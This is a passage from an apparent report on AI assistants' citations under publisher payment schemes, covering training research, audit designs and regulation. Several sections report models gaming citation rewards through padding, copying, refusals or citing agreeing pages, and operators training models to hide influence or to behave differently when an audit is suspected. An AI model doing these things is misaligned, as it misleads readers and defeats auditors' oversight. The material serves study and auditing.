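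This is the best evidence that training can make a model's credits match what influenced it, but the setting is much simpler than a web search. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the answers were short, and there was usually only one piece of information to credit. With two conflicting pieces, Qwen3-8B reached only 75%.

The training examples also have to cover every kind of source. A version trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting software tool results, falling from 72% to 53%. Even with broader training, the model hardly improved at crediting notes in the system prompt. Those notes supplied an answer, but the operator of a commercial assistant could also use the system prompt to steer the model towards partners, and the model might not disclose that influence either.

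A model that follows CREDIT's rule perfectly would not cite a page for a fact it already knew, even if it had also read the fact on that page. That suits a scheme that pays sources for changing the answer, but readers would still want a link.

### Choosing the passages first

A system can choose its sources before it writes, instead of correcting citations afterwards. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model selects short passages, plans which of them each sentence will use, and then writes the sentences. The selected passages become the citations. The researchers either prompted Google's Gemini or fine-tuned a smaller model on examples, so the method needs no reward signal.

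Human judges compared the prompted version, in which the model chooses passages before writing, with a system in which Gemini cites whole documents while writing. For answers to questions, the prompted version's citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for the other system. For summaries of several articles, it scored lower, at 79.9% compared with 89.3%, partly because shorter citations have less room for supporting details. About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the chosen passage or the one next to it.

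Such a miss wouldn't affect a publisher's payment, since the neighbouring sentence belongs to the same article. The short passages also cut the time people needed to check the citations from 59 seconds per answer to 35.

Because the model chooses the passages before writing, they have a better chance of influencing the answer than links added later. But a model can select a passage because it agrees with what the model learned in training, then write the sentence from that training rather than from the passage. In the version that people judged, the model planned and wrote the whole answer with access to all the selected passages, so one sentence could draw on a passage assigned to another. The judges assessed whether the cited passages supported the text, which would not reveal either problem.

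### Rewarding faithful reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents VERITAS, a method that adds two small rewards to Search-R1's reward for correct answers. One is for reasoning that uses the information the agent has just retrieved, and the other is for a final answer that appears in the reasoning before it. These rewards have weights of 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A language model trained to imitate judgements by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is used to check whether the reasoning uses the retrieved information.

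The most accurate version used only the reward for using retrieved information. Across seven sets of questions, its average score for using that information was 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Search-R1, and its share of correct answers was 44.7%, compared with 43.1%.

Xu and colleagues introduced this reward gradually, after the agent had gone through the training data once. When they applied it from the start, the score for using retrieved information reached 0.77, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. An ordinary trade-off between using retrieved information and answering correctly could produce the same numbers.

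Neither reward checks citations. The judge also compares texts without changing the retrieved information to see whether the answer changes, so an agent could take the answer from memory and then restate a page in its reasoning. VERITAS makes the written reasoning fit the evidence better, which may or may not make the citations more faithful.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a model can be trained to cite what it used. They trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had influenced it. It did so with a balanced accuracy of 74% in its reasoning, but accuracy in the final answer, the only part users see, stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

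### Penalising citations that follow planted words

Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their probe into a training penalty. During training, a program would run the probe on the model's answers and lower the reward whenever a citation moved to the altered passage. The penalty doesn't need a language model as a judge, and they expect it to take little compute. They have not yet trained a model with it.

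This training would probably make citations more stable, since it targets that behaviour directly. It is less clear whether it would also make them more faithful. Unless the program varied where the probe adds the words, a model could learn to ignore the ends of passages. A model that answers from memory and then cites the best match would still avoid the penalty.

The penalty could also teach a model to ignore evidence when the four copied words state the whole fact. To avoid this, the program would have to copy only fragments that prove nothing, such as "Heath Ledger plays the".

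### How citation rewards fail

Research agents, which read many pages for one report, give a model more opportunities to exploit a citation reward. Zhang and colleagues reward their agents for supporting the intermediate facts in a question as well as for the final answer. A fact counts if three conditions hold:

- The response names the people or things involved.
- The cited pages support the fact.
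- Other supported facts connect it to the final answer.

These facts contribute up to 30% of the reward, and only when the final answer is correct. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, the larger agent answered 24.8% of questions correctly when trained with this reward and 18.9% when rewarded only for correct answers. Its cited pages supported 6.6 facts per question with this reward and 5.3 without it.

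The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an unnecessary citation doesn't lower the score. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited addresses, to stop agents from padding their answers with links. An agent that needs four pages could still cite 16 more without lowering its score.

Padding also appeared in SelfCite, whose reward tends to select slightly longer citations. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model on these without correction, its average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens across the benchmark, and precision on one of the five question sets fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. They solved this by adding random nearby sentences to the citations in the less-preferred answers, so that length no longer indicated which answer was better. Precision on that set then rose to 82.3%.

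*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses the term "citation hacking" for when an agent cites every document it retrieved. Its reward penalizes irrelevant citations. That should discourage careless padding, but an agent could still cite relevant pages it never used.

Evaluators that count citations without opening them would encourage worse behaviour. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a preference model (a program that scores answers in place of a person) that used only surface features of the citations. It scored answers from instruction-trained models higher than those from models without such training 86% of the time, mainly because the instruction-trained models cited more. Those models also invented far more citations when asked for sources. Naboulsi says rewards may cause the inventions, but this is unproven. The study never changed a reward during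 training, and the models may simply have been following the instruction to provide sources.

Rewarding a model for citing pages that support its claims removes the benefit of inventing sources, but the model gets the full reward for citing any page that agrees. If it takes the height of a flood barrier from a newspaper and cites a city council page that gives the same figure, it gets the same reward as a model that cites the newspaper. Training could therefore make a model better at finding pages that match its claims without making it more likely to cite the ones it used.

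Models can also satisfy a support reward by changing what they write. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. They then tried two common defences, a limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals |
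|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% |
| Support reward, limited drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% |
| Support reward, copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% |

Copying raises a model's score because the passages nearly always support copied sentences. Suppose they support 95% of the sentences a model copies and 80% of those it writes itself. If the model raises the copied share from 40% to 70%, its score rises from 86% to 90.5%, although its own sentences are no more reliable. With the copying penalty, the model refused most questions and often wrote sentences that only repeated information from the question.

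Pham and colleagues reward each sentence separately, and only if it is supported, mostly in the model's own words, and more informative than the question. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. These answers are more useful, but the reward may make it harder to assign credit, because copied sentences, which have unusually clear origins, earn nothing.

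Other rewards depend on more than whether a page agrees. *REFACT* (2026) uses one reward for citations that can be traced to the source text and another for cited content that can answer the question. The first had mixed effects by itself, but the two together gave the best average results. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model for finding the paper that a human author cited at a given point in a text. Because a person wrote the text, finding the right paper doesn't show which sources influence the model's own writing.

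### How payment could enter the training

No published experiment appears to have included publishers' fees in a model's reward, so the risks here are inferred from how training works. They would arise most directly from a reward that combines the quality of an answer with the profit from it.

Even a tiny payment term could have a large effect. Pham et al. and Zhang et al. use versions of GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same question. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

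Suppose eight answers about the flood barrier are equally good. Four cite the council, and four cite a newspaper that charges a fee, for which the operator subtracts 0.01 from the reward. The rewards are 1.00 and 0.99, with an average of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the answers that cite the council a score of +1 and those that cite the newspaper −1. A deduction 50 times as large would produce the same scores. If half of the answers were wrong and earned nothing, the 0.01 deduction would change a score by only about 0.02. The payment term would therefore matter most when several pages support the sentence equally well, which is also when readers are least likely to notice a change.

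Payment could influence citations indirectly if a model is trained on engagement. A company might reward answers that users rate highly, click on or return to. If its licences let users open partners' articles without a subscription, answers that link to those articles may get better ratings than answers that link to paywalled ones. The model would then learn to favour partners even though the reward doesn't include revenue.

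The training examples can teach a model a preference too. Suppose an operator tells its assistant to prefer partners, then fine-tunes the next model on the assistant's past answers. The new model could keep the preference even after the operator deletes the instruction. SelfCite and CREDIT both train a model on its own answers, so an operator using either would need to generate those answers without commercial instructions.

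Better measurement of influence could also help an operator hide it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the labels they use to train a model to disclose what influenced its answers could also be used to train it to conceal this. An operator that owed a fee for each citation could train a model this way to omit the paid pages its answers depended on most.

Keeping payment out of citation training would require several precautions:

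- The reward would exclude revenue, publisher fees and any engagement measure that partners' contracts could affect.
- The program that scores citations would see neutral labels in place of publishers' names and addresses. Hiding only the list of contracts wouldn't be enough, since a language model may recognise a newspaper and know about its deal.
- The operator would choose between finished models without considering how much each one would pay publishers.

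Neutral labels can hide the difference between original reporting and a summary of it. Each label could mark the source as one or the other without naming the publisher.

Training a model to cite what it used can prevent bias only in its choice of citations. If the search ranking favours partners, the model will read more of their pages and cite them more, even if it cites exactly what it used.

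## How could an outsider test whether payment has bent the citations?

A reader who opens the links can't find this bias, because a favoured page may fully support its sentence. In the flood-barrier example, suppose an assistant would cite the newspaper in 30 of every 100 answers if there were no contract, and now cites it in 33. The three extra links look like the other 30, and all 33 lead to the right height. If the assistant instead cites the council more often to avoid fees, a reader would find nothing wrong with those links either. The bias shows only in how often each source is cited, so an auditor has to compare many answers and estimate what the rate would be without the payment.

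Simple counts are a poor basis for that estimate. Selvam and Ghosh found that their GPT-5.4 search agent cited 85% of the pages listed first in the results and 43% of those listed fifth. When they moved the same page above a matched competitor, its chance of being cited rose by only 8 percentage points, and in a second set of pages it didn't rise. The rest of the gap probably arose because better pages rank higher. Partners could likewise be cited more often than other publishers because their pages are better, not because of payment.

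### Exchange the labels

In a label swap, the auditor gives the model the same passages twice and swaps only the outlets' names, or a flag that marks some outlets as partners. If the model cites whichever passages carry a particular name or flag, the text can't be the reason.

The closest published example is a test for political leaning. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,340 questions about news events with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They ran each pair in both orders and repeated the experiment five times. With the real outlet names attached, GPT-4o gave the left-leaning outlets about 55% of its citations. The lean shrank in all five models when the researchers removed the names. When they swapped the names, it moved about as far again in the other direction, so the citations depended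 mostly on the outlet's name.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar swap on 12 newer models that chose products, hotels and academic papers. It kept each item's title and text but switched the source between one the model tended to prefer and one it tended to avoid. GPT-5.6 Luna selected the same product 27 points more often under the preferred source, and the same academic paper 14 points more often.

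The main difficulty with the test is that, as far as anyone knows, nobody paid for any of these preferences. A model may favour the *Financial Times* because of its contract or because of its reputation, and swapping the name changes both, so the test can't separate their effects. Song and colleagues also showed how a preference can arise without payment. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products and put one invented shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when the two products were equally good, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time.

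An auditor could run the same swap on rival companies' models and look for a preference that appears only in models whose maker has a contract with the publisher. That would be better evidence, but models differ for other reasons too, even within one company. GPT-5.4 nano tended to avoid Amazon's listings, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred them.

An auditor could label one invented newspaper as a partner, then move the label to another. Invented newspapers have no reputation to influence the model. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented outlets for the same reason in *Whose Facts Win?*, which studied how models treat different types of source. Both newspapers need to be invented because models favour names they know. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brands in AI search, found that a page for the same invented product ranked 0.19 positions higher under a lesser-known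 real brand than under an invented one.

In their flight experiments, Wu and colleagues named the sponsors in the system prompt, which comes close to this version of the test. A test with an invented flag shows what a model does when it is told who pays, but not whether an operator gives it that information.

Small details of the labels can spoil the test:

- *The address matters as well as the name.* In nine of the eleven models that Song and colleagues compared, most of the effect of showing the source came from the web address alone. An auditor who swaps the names but leaves the addresses may find almost nothing.
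- *Different forms of a name can have different effects.* Khan et al. found that GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on X. The label should have the form that the real assistant receives.
- *The text may reveal the outlet.* The researchers behind *The Popular Get More Popular* asked a model to guess the original brand from the altered page, which is a sensible check for newspapers with a recognisable style.

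The auditor must control what the model reads. Developers can do this through a company's programming interface, but ordinary users of the app can't. A rough substitute is to compare citations of the same agency story on the live web, since partners and other newspapers often both publish it. The text is the same, but the sites still differ in search ranking and in which crawlers they allow.

### How many answers does a label swap need?

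An auditor who wants to detect a rise from 30% to 33% needs about 3,760 independent answers with each label, or 7,520 in total. This assumes two conventional standards. The test should detect a real rise of that size 80% of the time (its power), and it should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference. These standards correspond to the numbers 0.842 and 1.960 in the formula:

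*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The products in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance at each rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many answers.

Asking the same questions under both labels can reduce the number. Some questions almost always lead to a citation of the newspaper and others almost never do. With two separate sets of questions, one set may happen to contain more of the favourable ones. With paired questions this cancels out, and only the questions where the model cites the newspaper under one label but not the other carry information. If *d* is their share, the auditor needs roughly

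*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × *d* / 0.03²

questions, each answered twice. If the two answers were unrelated, *d* would be about 43% and pairing would save nothing. If the labels made no difference, *d* would be close to the 15% of citation decisions that changed between Selvam and Ghosh's identical runs, and the auditor would need about 1,310 questions and 2,620 answers. A real effect of the label would raise *d* a little, so 1,600 questions would be safer.

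That reduction depends on giving the model the same search results both times. If the assistant runs a new search for each answer, the cited pages change much more, and *d* moves back towards 43%.

The answers also have to be independent. Selvam and Ghosh tested 113 pairs of pages but counted them as 89 groups, because some questions were about the same fact. With 89 groups, they could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more. By the same arithmetic, detecting a 3-point effect would take about eight times as many groups.

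Repeating each question helps less than adding new ones. In that study, random differences between answers to the same question accounted for 45% of the variance in the measured effects. Generating two answers per question would therefore cut the variance by about 22%, but would require twice as many answers.

An auditor who tests 20 partners separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that risk, Khan and Bhuyan chose their main outcome and comparisons before scoring the answers, then applied a stricter threshold.

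### Compare influence with credit

The removal test measures whether the assistant's citations match the influence of the pages it read. The auditor deletes each page from the model's input in turn, including the pages that the answer didn't cite, and generates the answer again. Each page then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it changed the answer and whether the assistant cited it. Comparing partners with other publishers might give a table like this one, with invented numbers:

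| | Partner pages cited | Other pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the page changes the answer | 80% | 79% |
| Removing the page changes nothing | 45% | 25% |

This pattern would suggest over-citing, because partners get more credit for pages that made no difference. If the assistant cited only 60% of the influential partner pages but 79% of the other influential pages, that would suggest under-citing.

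The auditor needs every page the model read, and those pages are rarely public. An auditor who removes only the cited pages would miss any uncited pages that informed the answer.

Selvam and Ghosh's study shows how to run such a test when the records exist. They saved every message and search result from their agent's work, rebuilt each conversation with live search switched off, and changed one thing. A program compared the new input with the original and would have stopped the run if anything else had changed. The same method would work if the change were deleting pages.

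Answers vary by chance, and this can look like a page's influence. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers with nothing changed, the number of citations to the page they were studying stayed the same in only 62% of them. The auditor therefore also has to rerun the original input, and count a page as influential only if deleting it changes the answer more than rerunning the input does. Deleting a page also moves the later ones up the list, so it is better to replace the page with a neutral placeholder.

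Removing a page that influenced the answer may not change it, because another page can supply the same facts, as can the model's own memory. This affects the comparison if it happens more often to partners than to other publishers. Large newspapers carry many agency stories that other sites also publish, so their pages may seem to have no influence while still being cited. The auditor could check for this by removing all copies of a story together.

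### Plant words on both kinds of page

The planting probe can show whether the assistant cites partners' pages on weaker grounds than other publishers' pages. The auditor runs it once with the words planted in uncited partner pages and once with them planted in uncited pages from publishers without contracts. If the citation moved to partners in 17% of cases and to other publishers in 14%, the planted words wouldn't explain the partners' advantage.

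Distinguishing 17% from 14% takes about 2,280 planted phrases for each kind of page, at the same power and false-alarm rate as before. Khan and Bhuyan had fewer than 900 in each of their collections.

Khan and Bhuyan also found that it is misleading to count only the reruns in which the copied words reappear, as Wallat and colleagues did. The words came back in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model had written them the first time. Their reappearance is therefore not evidence that the planting worked, so Khan and Bhuyan scored every case.

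The partner pages and the other pages have to be alike, since Khan and Bhuyan's rates were much lower for web pages than for Wikipedia. If most partners were news sites and most of the other pages came from Wikipedia, the probe would show a large difference unrelated to payment. The best solution is to combine the probe with a label swap, so that the same altered passage appears once under a partner's name and once under another outlet's.

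Like the label swap, the probe requires the tester to control the passages. It tests only how the model chooses among pages it has already received, so it would miss an operator that favours partners in the search ranking.

### Compare before and after a contract

The remaining test works on the live product and covers every stage from search to display. The auditor asks the same questions every week, starting well before a contract begins, and counts how often the assistant cites the publisher. The auditor also counts the publisher's citations on other assistants as a control, because a big story should raise citations on all of them, whereas the contract should affect only one company's assistant.

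Other assistants can't control for a change to the assistant itself. The marketing agency Seer Interactive reports that its measure of ChatGPT's citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4, presumably per answer, starting on 1 December 2025. A newspaper that had signed with OpenAI that day could have gained about 80% more citations without any special treatment. The auditor therefore also needs publishers without contracts, as in this invented example:

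| Citations per 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New partner, on the assistant that pays it | 20 | 40 |
| New partner, on other assistants | 20 | 22 |
| Publishers without contracts, on the paying assistant | 20 | 36 |
| Publishers without contracts, on other assistants | 20 | 20 |

The partner's citations doubled on the assistant it has a contract with and rose 10% on other assistants, an apparent relative gain of 82% (2.0 / 1.1). But publishers without contracts gained 80% on the same assistant, and dividing by that as well leaves a gain of about 1%.

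The contract can also raise citations just by giving the assistant's crawlers access to the publisher's pages. The American think tank FDD (2026) cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their content. The auditor should record when each site allows the crawlers and, if possible, compare the new partner with sites that opened their pages without a deal.

Rival assistants are imperfect controls because they rely on different outlets. Yang compared the mix of news sites that models cited, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. The auditor should therefore check that, before the contract, the publisher's citations rose and fell together across the assistants. A rival can no longer serve as a control once it also signs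 a contract with the publisher.

Citations are easy to miscount. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) points out that a redirect link can hide the publisher's address and that language versions of one site can look like separate sources. If an assistant changed its link format in the month a contract began, an outsider who missed the change could record an increase in citations that never happened.

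### What each level of access allows

Anyone can see an assistant's answers and links, and with enough patience that is sufficient for a before-and-after comparison. The other tests need more.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public app | Count citations over time | Pages the model read but didn't cite |
| The programming interface | Supply passages, swap labels, plant words, delete pages | The app's own instructions, ranking and link selection |
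| Retrieval logs | See which pages ranked where and which the model read | Which publishers earn money, and for what |
| Payment records | Match citations to contracts, payment triggers and dates | Whether the contract caused the difference |
| Replay inside the operator's system | Rerun real questions with payment information switched off | Effects that training has already built into the model |

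An outsider can reconstruct some retrieval. Chen and Koudas did so by replaying searches through the programming interface and comparing the results with 90 days of recorded answers. But a replay can't show whether the public app later adds a preference for partners. The Hamburg comparison of ChatGPT's website and developers' interface showed that the two can behave differently. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, notes that most research on models as shopping assistants uses programming interfaces and questions written by researchers.

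Public lists of deals are a weak substitute for payment records. If a fifth of the publishers that an auditor treats as unpaid actually have contracts, a real gap of 3 points shrinks to 2.4, and the auditor would need about 5,900 answers per group instead of 3,760. A flat licence and a fee per citation can also bias citations in opposite directions, so an auditor who pools publishers with different contracts could miss both biases because they cancel out.

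No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined retrieval logs with payment records. The nearest design is Liu's simulation of commissions on travel bookings, in which Liu sets the payments and so knows them exactly. Liu also checks for refusals, repeated templates and other technical failures before counting a message as steering. Citation audits need similar checks. When Selvam and Ghosh replayed their conversations on Grok 4.3, only 45% of its first responses followed the required citation format. Discarding the rest could distort the comparison if one label led to more formatting failures than the other.

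### If the operator recognises the test

An operator could drop its preference for paying partners whenever it suspects an audit. Thousands of near-identical questions from one developer account are easy to spot, as are invented newspapers and sentence fragments at the ends of passages. The operator could also apply the preference only in its public app, in which case a label swap through the programming interface would not detect it, however large the sample.

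An outsider can't rely on asking the assistant whether it favours partners. Khan et al. found that a model's answers to direct questions about its preferences can differ widely from the preferences it shows when choosing between articles. They conclude that an audit has to closely resemble real use.

As a precaution, testers can collect answers from volunteers' ordinary accounts, using questions the volunteers would ask anyway, and compare them with the answers to the same questions through the programming interface. A large difference would show that tests run through the interface are weak evidence about the app, though it wouldn't prove favouritism.

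The logs need a similar check, since an operator could remove inconvenient entries before handing them over. The auditor can secretly record a few thousand answers, then request the logs for those conversations. Every cited page should appear in the logs, with a date that matches the recording. This can reveal missing records of cited pages, but not of pages the model read and never cited. To detect those, the auditor would need the operator to store a tamper-evident record of the model's input when it writes each answer.

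## Who can see how paid citations are counted, and what must be disclosed?

An auditor with an operator's logs and payment records could check whether the operator pays publishers what it owes them. Publishers see much less, and there is little sign that assistants tell readers which cited publishers are paid.

### What publishers can see

The four programmes that pay for something close to use differ in how much they report to publishers.

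| Programme | What a publisher sees | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI contribution pilot | A monthly earnings figure, with some history | The pages and answers that earned the money, and how Google judged them |
| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | Reports on how buyers used and valued its content | The method for measuring value |
| Ceramic.ai, through Cloudflare | Top queries, the page and snippet that appeared, and average position | A complete count of appearances |
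| Parallel's Index | Queries answered, how often agents refer to the site, and how unusual its contribution is | The formula and the value of each task |

Suppose a newspaper's earnings from Google's pilot fall from $1,200 one month to $900 the next. Its pages may have contributed to fewer answers, or Google may have judged them more strictly or paid less for each contribution. The earnings panel in the screenshots that Davies and Guaglione saw wouldn't show which had happened.

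Ceramic's reports are easier to check because a publisher could run the listed queries and see whether its page appears near the stated position, although this wouldn't confirm the total number of appearances.

In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar says access to premium content led to more successful sessions, clicks and citations. So Microsoft seems to track citations when it tests what the content is worth, but Kolar doesn't say whether citations affect payment.

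A publisher with a flat licence may want to check whether it is getting the visibility it was promised. OpenAI's new Business Hub could help a little. Rijo (2026) reports in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* that the hub shows businesses how often ChatGPT mentions them and how often users click, but not the users' prompts. The article's example has 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days. A mention isn't necessarily a citation, and without the prompts a publisher can't repeat the users' questions.

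Clicks alone would be a poor measure of how often an assistant cites a publisher. Brookings reports that publishers with direct deals at first had much higher click-through rates from AI products than other publishers. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen about sixfold. A publisher with a deal could therefore lose most of its clicks even if the assistant cited it as often as before.

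### Can a publisher demand an audit?

The public descriptions of these four programmes don't mention a right to an independent audit. The contracts are mostly private, and some may include such a right.

A large publisher can ask for an audit clause, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard contract. Microsoft negotiated separately with its pilot partners, but it plans a common contract that publishers can accept with a click. It used such a contract for its news portal MSN, which now carries 18,000 brands. Kolar said the new contract wasn't final. If it included an audit clause, thousands of small publishers could gain audit rights at once.

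Digiday reports that OpenAI revised the terms of its Business Hub, a free reporting tool, after concerns that the original wording could restrict businesses' legal claims.

Payment per crawl is easier to audit because publishers have their own server logs. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) notes that the payment systems often also log access for billing, which allows "some degree of auditability".

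### What readers are told

The same programme descriptions don't mention a label for paid publishers. To find out which publishers are paid, a reader would have to look up the deals, and not all of them are public. IPPR warns that favouring some outlets could amplify particular viewpoints without users' knowledge. It proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where an AI answer comes from and what shaped it.

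The wording of such a label would matter, because "sponsored" would wrongly suggest that the publisher had paid. "OpenAI pays this publisher" would be accurate for a flat licence. A label might still have little effect on readers. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label and a warning barely changed which books people chose.

OpenAI has said that advertisements don't change ChatGPT's answers, but that statement doesn't cover publishers with licences. A 2024 remark about partners by OpenAI's Adam Fry ruled out only automatic priority.

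Google has described what it wants to pay for. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*, quotes a Google policy paper about working with sites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to AI responses. Google does not promise there that the payments won't influence which sites the responses use. The policy paper also supports an independent AI regulator, which would verify safety and security standards but not citation counts.

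### Disclosure law when the platform pays

Disclosure rules for search mostly address businesses that pay a platform to list them higher. Under a publisher licence, the platform pays the publisher, so the rules don't obviously apply. They may still apply if the publisher accepts less money in return for visibility.

Suppose a newspaper would license its articles for $10 million, but accepts $8 million because the platform promises that its assistant will feature them prominently. The newspaper sends the platform no money, but it has in effect paid $2 million for placement.

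In 2013, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to search engines that consumers expect ordinary results to be ranked by relevance, not by payment from a third party, so failing to distinguish paid results could be deceptive. The letters were about advertising and don't mention licences. However, the general legal test for deception is whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, regardless of who pays. An undisclosed promise to display a source prominently could therefore be deceptive, particularly if the company also said it chose its sources purely on merit.

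European Union law comes closer to covering the $2 million discount. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't clearly disclose "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". According to the preamble of the 2019 directive that added this ban, payment can be indirect, such as when a business accepts extra obligations towards the platform that have the specific effect of raising its ranking.

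A regulator would still have to show that the discount was payment for prominence specifically, and argue that the newspaper's articles are "products" and the assistant's citations are search results. Both arguments are plausible, because the directive's definition of products is broad enough to include digital content and its definition of ranking applies whatever technology presents the results.

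A flat-fee licence with no promise about visibility would probably fall outside both sets of rules, even if the assistant cited the partner more. An assistant that cited partners less to save fees would probably fall outside them too.

### The UK's rules for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) prohibits Google from considering whether a publisher has "other commercial or contractual arrangements with Google" when it ranks or presents organic (unpaid) results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. The rule is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which is dated 17 June 2026 and takes effect on 17 December.

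The rule therefore forbids Google from promoting a partner because of its contract or demoting one to save money. During the consultation, some respondents asked the CMA to name AI licensing deals in the rule. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the existing wording covers them.

The notice's exemption for "paid-for" content appears to be for advertising, because the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* explain the term as "sponsored" content. Without that explanation, the exemption might seem to include articles that Google has paid to license.

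The rule has other limits:

- It applies only to Google, and only to results shown to people in the UK.
- It covers Google's search services but not the separate Gemini app, although Google's pilot pays for contributions there too.
- It concerns what Google takes into account, so it may not stop drift, which can happen without anyone considering a contract.

Google must publish enough about its ranking for publishers to spot possible discrimination. It must also give them 15 or 30 business days' notice of important changes, depending on the kind. If at least 50 publishers report concerns about a change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. That process doesn't cover complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's, which a newspaper might have if a rival had signed a contract.

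### Attribution without a test of contribution

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) deals with citations more directly. It requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and to give users a clear way to reach that content. Most of the requirement was due to take effect on 3 December 2026.

The CMA doesn't say whether "accurately" refers to correctness or faithfulness, but it says users should be able to understand "what sources informed" a response, which suggests faithfulness. However, it may assess the rule by counting links or gathering evidence of users' trust, and neither would reveal a post-rationalised citation.

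An earlier draft of the CMA's guidance referred to content that makes a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that determining which content does so is inherently difficult, and that Google might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped the phrase, citing its ambiguity and the technical difficulty.

Google's pilot pays publishers on almost the same test that Google described to the regulator as so difficult. The two positions are compatible, because a rough estimate may be good enough for an optional payment but not for a legal duty. Publishers in the pilot still have good reason to ask how Google makes the judgement.

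The CMA's rules improve reporting by requiring Google to tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how often users click on it, separately from the rest of Search. Google must also label the visits that come from those features. Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and some wanted to know why Google crawls their pages and which types of question lead Google to use them. The CMA didn't expand the required data. A page that informed an answer but received no link would probably not appear in these figures.

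Several respondents also asked for an independent audit at the start. Google called this inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA didn't require it. Instead, Google will send the CMA compliance reports every six months in the first year and usually once a year after that. The CMA expects Google to publish only a summary or a non-confidential version of these reports. The CMA can still commission a report from an outside expert if it has concerns.

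### The European cases

The European Commission is investigating whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation or a chance to refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

The EU antitrust case was still open in September 2026. Regulators sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's proposed opt-out (*EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, Reuters report in The Express Tribune, 2026). In October, five French publisher groups added a complaint with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

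A French press association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). If these complaints succeed, more publishers may be paid, but someone would still have to decide how to calculate what they are owed.

### Collective licensing and independent audits

Under collective licensing, one organisation negotiates and collects payments for many publishers. Brookings, which discloses Google and Microsoft among its donors, recommends collective licensing and mandatory transparency about deal terms and use. In its commentary, Brookings favours a statutory licence (a right to use content at rates set under the law) that publishers could opt out of to make their own deals. IPPR also supports collective licensing. Several large British news organisations, including the BBC, *The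 Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, have formed a coalition, SPUR, to develop licensing standards.

Music royalties show how an audit right can work. In the United States, online radio services can play recordings under a statutory licence, and the organisation SoundExchange collects the royalties. Federal regulations let it send an independent auditor to a service once a year to check up to three previous years. SoundExchange pays for the audit unless the service underpaid by 10% or more, in which case the service pays. A service that owed $1 million and paid only $850,000 would have to pay the auditor's reasonable costs as well as the shortfall.

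The comparison works best for crawls, search appearances and citations, which a computer can log much as it logs a song. When Google or Parallel judges how much a source contributed, an auditor could confirm that the company applied its formula consistently, but would need removal tests on a sample of answers to check whether the formula measured influence.

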